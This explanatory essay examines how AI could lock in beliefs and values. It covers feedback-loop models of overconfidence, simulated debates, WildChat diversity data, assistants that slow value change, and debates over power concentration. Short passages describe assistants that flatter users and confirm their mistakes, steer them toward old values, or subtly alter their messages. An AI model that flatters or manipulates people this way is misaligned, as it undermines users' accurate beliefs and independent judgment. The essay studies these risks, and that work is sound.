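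False beliefs and bad values can both become locked in, but false beliefs are easier to correct. Someone who is wrong about the planets will eventually predict an eclipse for the wrong day, but a person can be right about every fact and still think that slaves' suffering doesn't matter. Beliefs and values are often connected, though. Defenders of slavery relied on false claims about the people they enslaved, so losing the evidence against a false belief can also protect a bad value.

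Values can be locked in for one person or for a whole society. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses the term "reward lock-in" for cases where an AI system keeps one person unnaturally attached to certain preferences. If a million people were each stuck with different preferences, no one's preferences would change, but society would remain varied.

### Counting the same evidence twice

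*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how a group could become permanently attached to a false belief by consulting an AI that learns from the group.

Suppose 100 people want to know how many people lived in the priest's valley in 1790. Each keeps finding her own clues, which are subject to random error. In every round, each person tells a language model her current estimate and how sure she is of it. The model combines the estimates and gives everyone the result, which each person then combines with her own clues.

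A user becomes more confident when the model's answer matches her estimate, because she treats the answer as independent evidence. But the answer already includes her earlier estimate, so she counts it twice. In the next round, the model incorporates her increased confidence as new evidence and passes it on to everyone else.

Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each person's stated certainty and λ₂ the weight people give to the model's. A weight of 0.1 means treating a source as a tenth as certain as it claims to be. If N is the number of people plus the model, the group's confidence returns from each trip through the model multiplied by

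(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂.

If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and new clues lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially, while new clues arrive only at a steady rate. The group then settles on a false value, and no amount of later evidence can correct it.

With 100 people and one model, equal weights of 0.1 put the group exactly at the threshold of 1. Weights of 0.12 raise the number to 1.44, and after ten trips the group's first impressions return with 38 times their original weight. With weights of 0.08, they return with about 1% of it. Qiu and colleagues also ran 15 simulations at each of several values of the number. The runs approached the truth at 0.9, but every run settled on a false value at 1.1.

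In this theorem, a "false" value is any value that isn't exactly right. The average of 100 people's first clues is typically off by a tenth as much as one person's clue, so the group could end up permanently overconfident in a value close to the truth. The error would be larger if everyone's clues were wrong in the same direction, but then collecting more clues without an AI wouldn't help either.

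Nobody has measured the two weights for a real chatbot. Under the formula, equal weights of 0.001 are enough to cause lock-in among a million people, which makes it look almost certain for a chatbot with millions of users. But Qiu and colleagues warn that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. Their analysis also leaves out fact-checking and whatever a chatbot learns independently of people, both of which work against lock-in. The double counting also depends on everyone treating the chatbot as an independent source. A person who knew that it was partly repeating her own view could discount it.

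A similar loop can form between one user and one assistant. By the formula, lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1, so at least one of them must give the other's view more weight than its stated certainty deserves. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a user whose flattering assistant confirms her mistakes, and finds that she can weaken the loop and recover an accurate belief by staying open and prudent.

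The theorem concerns a group whose members are all trying to estimate the same number. It explains how the group could become too confident to learn, but not how a group forgets a minority view, because the model contains no such views.

### Simulated debaters and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with views taken from Reddit's debating forum r/ChangeMyView on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that read everyone's views and announced a summary. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert and revised their views after each announcement.

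Another model rated each view from 0 to 1, with 0 and 1 as opposite extremes. On the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the views began in two camps and averaged about 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. Views on the other topics also ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held over eight runs.

This simulation shows that such a loop can erase disagreement when participants are told to trust an authority and never receive outside evidence. But one small model played both the people and the authority, so the drift to extremes may reflect that model's tendencies. Real people also have relationships and experiences that a chatbot's summary doesn't change. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include new evidence, because a belief is locked in only if it resists such evidence.

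They then looked for signs of narrowing in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come mostly from automated programs, extracted the concepts from the rest, and arranged them in a tree with broad subjects at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

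The diversity score depends on how far up the tree one has to go to find a branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. If the tree has a million concepts and that branch typically has 1,000, the score is 0.5. The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

The diversity of value-related concepts fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. People may have divided their work between the cheaper and the better model, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

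They also checked whether the trend changed when a new version of a model replaced the old one. A gradual change in who used the site, or why, would be unlikely to change the trend suddenly on that exact date. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates for which they had data. Other measures mostly agreed, but one turned slightly upwards at the last GPT-3.5 update. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, though the result was statistically significant on only two.

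The bends are suggestive, but an update changes a model's abilities and style as well as its opinions, so people may have brought it different tasks. A bend at an update could also show only half of the loop, that models influence what people write, and not that the new version had learned its views from earlier users. And what people ask a chatbot about is a poor guide to what they believe, since someone who spends a month asking about tax law hasn't necessarily lost interest in religion.

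Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't yet certain why diversity fell. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for some users. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a direct reply.

### Assistants that hold on to old values

A personal assistant could also slow changes in values by reminding people of what they used to want. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model people whose assistants keep a running record of their values. Three rates matter. The assistant pulls its user towards the recorded values at rate α, she adapts to her circumstances at rate w, and the assistant updates its record at rate λ. If circumstances change at a constant speed, her values lag behind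 them by

(α + λ) / (λw) steps.

Without the assistant's influence, the lag is 1/w. With the paper's default settings (w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the assistant doubles the lag from 20 steps to 40. If α rises to 0.5, the lag reaches 120 steps. If the assistant also updates its record five times as fast, the lag returns to 40 steps.

People in this model use an assistant more if it agrees with them, whether or not either is right about the world. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap. After a severe simulated shock, people under strong influence kept using their assistants, and their values stayed far from those that suited the new conditions. However, the simulation stopped 120 steps after the shock. With the default settings, the equations imply that this gap is long-lasting but not permanent, halving about every 90 steps under strong influence and every 32 under weak influence.

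The delay isn't always bad, either. The model assumes that circumstances determine which values are best, but these might include a government that rewards people for denouncing their neighbours. Someone whose assistant kept reminding her of her old values might be slower to join in. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can be a moral necessity.

One of their examples matters for small traditions. In it, a user and her assistant followed society-wide values, with a lag, but drifted away from the values that suited her own community. The researchers had given society-wide values 40 dimensions and local values 20, and the larger set dominated.

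### From rare alternatives to lasting lock-in

Five things have to happen before a loss of rare knowledge could lock in a worldview. Alternatives to the majority view have to become rare in what people read, and people have to stop looking for them. Institutions and AI models then have to reinforce the majority view, outside sources have to fail to correct it, and later attempts to recover the alternatives have to fail. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five would be about 17%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the argument as a whole is a good deal weaker than its individual steps.

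The evidence that alternatives are becoming rare is mixed. Models leave many unusual arguments out of their ordinary answers, as the comparison with *New York Times* essays showed. But newer models have offered a wider range of claims than older ones, and developers still have the old texts. Minority views are therefore becoming harder to find by chance in some places, but they are not becoming rare in the written record.

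**People stop looking beyond AI.** Readers click on fewer sources when they get an AI answer, and programmers have largely stopped asking each other questions in public. Worldviews may hold up better than programming tips because people have other reasons to keep them. A small church, for example, teaches its children its beliefs whether or not outsiders are curious about them. A tradition that exists only in books is more vulnerable to neglect, since nobody alive has a stake in it.

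**Institutions and models can reinforce the majority view.** Post-training can tilt a model's answers towards the majority view, and institutions could add to this. Qiu and colleagues give the example of science, where researchers may use language models to write papers and reviewers may use them to judge those papers, so that the models' preferences affect what gets published. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who communicate through an AI that slightly alters their messages. The effect of the AI's bias grows as people respond to one another's altered opinions, even though the AI never changes.

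*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that assistants that agree too readily could create a personal echo chamber for each user. This would harden minority views as much as any others, so the result might be a society of people who disagree and are unwilling to change their minds.

False beliefs about the physical world would probably be corrected from outside the loop, because bridges still fall down if engineers get the facts wrong. Values have no such test, but the people they harm usually notice and have good reason to object, whatever a chatbot tells them. Rival companies and states also help, since each has something to gain from pointing out the others' mistakes, though they help less on questions where their models give the same answers.

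AI can also weaken entrenched beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The same persuasiveness could also promote false beliefs.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes the best case that outside correction could fail. Developers can keep text from before chatbots and pay people to write more, but this can't restore the independence of people whose thinking AI has already shaped. Their new writing would still repeat the models' views, which is a weakness in the plan to rely on fresh data. How serious this weakness is depends on how much independence people keep, and they have never been fully independent of the books and sermons of their time. Correction works only if some people notice something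 the models missed and can tell others.

**Recovery fails.** This step is the least convincing, because a neglected worldview can return if its texts survive. In ancient China, the Mohists argued for equal concern for all people and against wars of aggression. Confucianism, a rival school, later became the official doctrine, and the Mohist school died out. But much of its main book survived in a collection of Daoist scriptures, and Chinese scholars began to edit and study it again in the 18th century, after about two thousand years of neglect.

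AI makes this kind of revival easier. It can transcribe a manuscript, translate it and explain its arguments to someone who has never studied the period. That person can then ask how a Mohist might have judged a present-day war. But the revival may be incomplete. Scholars can read the Mohists' arguments, but they can't join a Mohist community or learn its way of life from its members.

Some ideas can return even without records. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill rejects the comforting belief that truth always defeats persecution, but he hoped that later generations would rediscover a true opinion repeatedly until it reappeared at a time when it could survive. Among the movements that persecutors crushed, he lists the Albigensians, or Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. MacAskill uses the same example. A crusade that began in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, and the sect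 had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

His hope is more plausible for moral arguments than for local facts. People can work out again that it is wrong to kill someone for their beliefs, but not how one valley treated burns. Losing the books that argue against a value would therefore not be enough to lock it in permanently. Something would also have to stop people from thinking of the arguments again, or from acting on them.

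### Lock-in with every archive intact

Concentrated power could lock in values even if no knowledge were lost. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines a dominant country, company or alliance that writes a constitution and builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities or better, to enforce it. The rulers store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors still have the same goals.

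Rulers might also stop dying, or leave digital copies of themselves in charge. They could design new minds, most of them AIs, to approve of the regime, leaving no dissent to suppress. Even a modest hold on power could become permanent if a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next 20 years, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. A complete collection of dissenting literature would not threaten such a regime if nobody who read it was willing or able to act on it.

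The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of value lock-in. In his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values, and old software tends to decay even though people can copy it perfectly. He also doubts that a single AI would take over suddenly.

Hanson is more worried about one proposed remedy. MacAskill favours rules that would stop any one country or ideology from crowding out the others. He admits that this creates a "lock-in paradox", because people would have to fix some institutions in place to keep everything else open. Hanson replies that a body strong enough to limit competition between societies could itself freeze their values. *What is lock-in* suggests permanently protecting the right to criticise anything, which might avoid this problem,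 though someone would still have to enforce that rule.

A world with several powers could also lock in values. If defence became permanently easier than attack, rival blocs could survive side by side for a very long time, each with its own fixed values. The world would look varied, but a person born into one bloc might never be able to change its values.

MacAskill and Peterson also disagree about the effect of new generations. In Peterson's simulation, public knowledge keeps narrowing because each generation inherits a smaller idea of what there is to know. MacAskill sees new generations as a source of moral progress, since young people don't simply copy their parents' values, and he worries that technology could end this. Both can be right, because a generation can question the values it was taught without knowing about alternatives that earlier generations forgot.

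Losing rare knowledge isn't necessary for lock-in and probably isn't sufficient, but it could affect which values become locked in. If a small group writes lasting rules for powerful AI systems, it will draw on the perspectives its members know and take seriously at the time. A tradition that has been out of view for only 20 years could then be left out permanently, even if its books survive and historians rediscover it a decade later.

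This is the most plausible link between the two problems, but it depends on such a moment occurring. MacAskill thinks one is fairly likely this century, while Hanson considers him far too confident about a sudden takeover. Evidence about search engines or training data cannot settle that disagreement.

### What a minority view is worth

Mill gives several reasons to let people hear unpopular opinions. The opinion may be true, and those who silence it would have to be infallible to know that it isn't. Even a mostly false opinion may contain some truth that the majority view lacks. And if the majority is entirely right, people who never have to defend their view come to hold it as a prejudice and gradually forget what it means. Mill was thinking of censorship and social pressure, but people also miss the benefits of hearing an unpopular opinion when they never come across it.

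In passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill says that people improve their moral views mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and by persuading others. He therefore wants free speech, political experiments and, ideally, a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible. A review of his book in Prospect supports a society that values moral exploration more than any particular moral position. The abolition of slavery shows why, since for most of history few people with any power thought that slavery should end everywhere, and a society that had settled its values then would have kept it.

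A theorem by Scott Page, which Tomašev and colleagues cite, shows how much variety improves a group's numerical estimates. The squared error of the group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. If the right answer is 100 and two people guess 90 and 114, their average is 102, which is off by 2. If the second person instead copies the first, the average is 90, which is off by 10, even though the second person's own guess is now closer to the right answer.

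But variety isn't always useful. A third person who guesses 400 makes the group more diverse and its average much worse. Many rare views are rare because people examined them and found them false or cruel. Mill's argument supports keeping such views available for people to examine, but it doesn't require a chatbot to give them equal space.

Preserving any particular tradition is also harder to justify than preserving variety in general. New minorities keep forming, and some will reach the conclusions of older ones without having heard of them. Europe still produced plenty of critics of the Church after the Cathars disappeared. But new minorities can't reproduce the experience of older ones. A philosopher can imagine a society without prisons, but would need the records of a community that lived without them to learn how it dealt with a murderer.

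### When agreement is progress

A fall in the variety of beliefs, such as the one in the WildChat messages, isn't evidence of harm unless one also knows which beliefs disappeared and why. Any measure of diversity would have recorded a loss when people came to accept Copernicus's theory. Fewer people now believe that the sun circles the earth or that some people are born to be slaves, and hardly anyone would want those beliefs to become common again.

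Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses two ways people might deliberately bring about a very good future. Everyone could converge on the right moral view, or only some people could, while groups that still disagree trade and compromise with one another. The second is more likely, according to the essay. This second way also leaves more room for error, because some people would still hold a different view if the majority turned out to be wrong.

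One way to tell progress from forgetting is to ask whether people who know the alternative still reject it, since people who have never heard of it can't have rejected it. An astronomer, for example, can explain why someone might think the sun circles the earth and why that is wrong. Researchers could test this by asking people every few years to make the best case for a view they oppose, without help from an AI, and having people who hold that view judge the answers. If opposition to the view stayed constant while the answers got worse, people would still be rejecting the view but would no longer know why.
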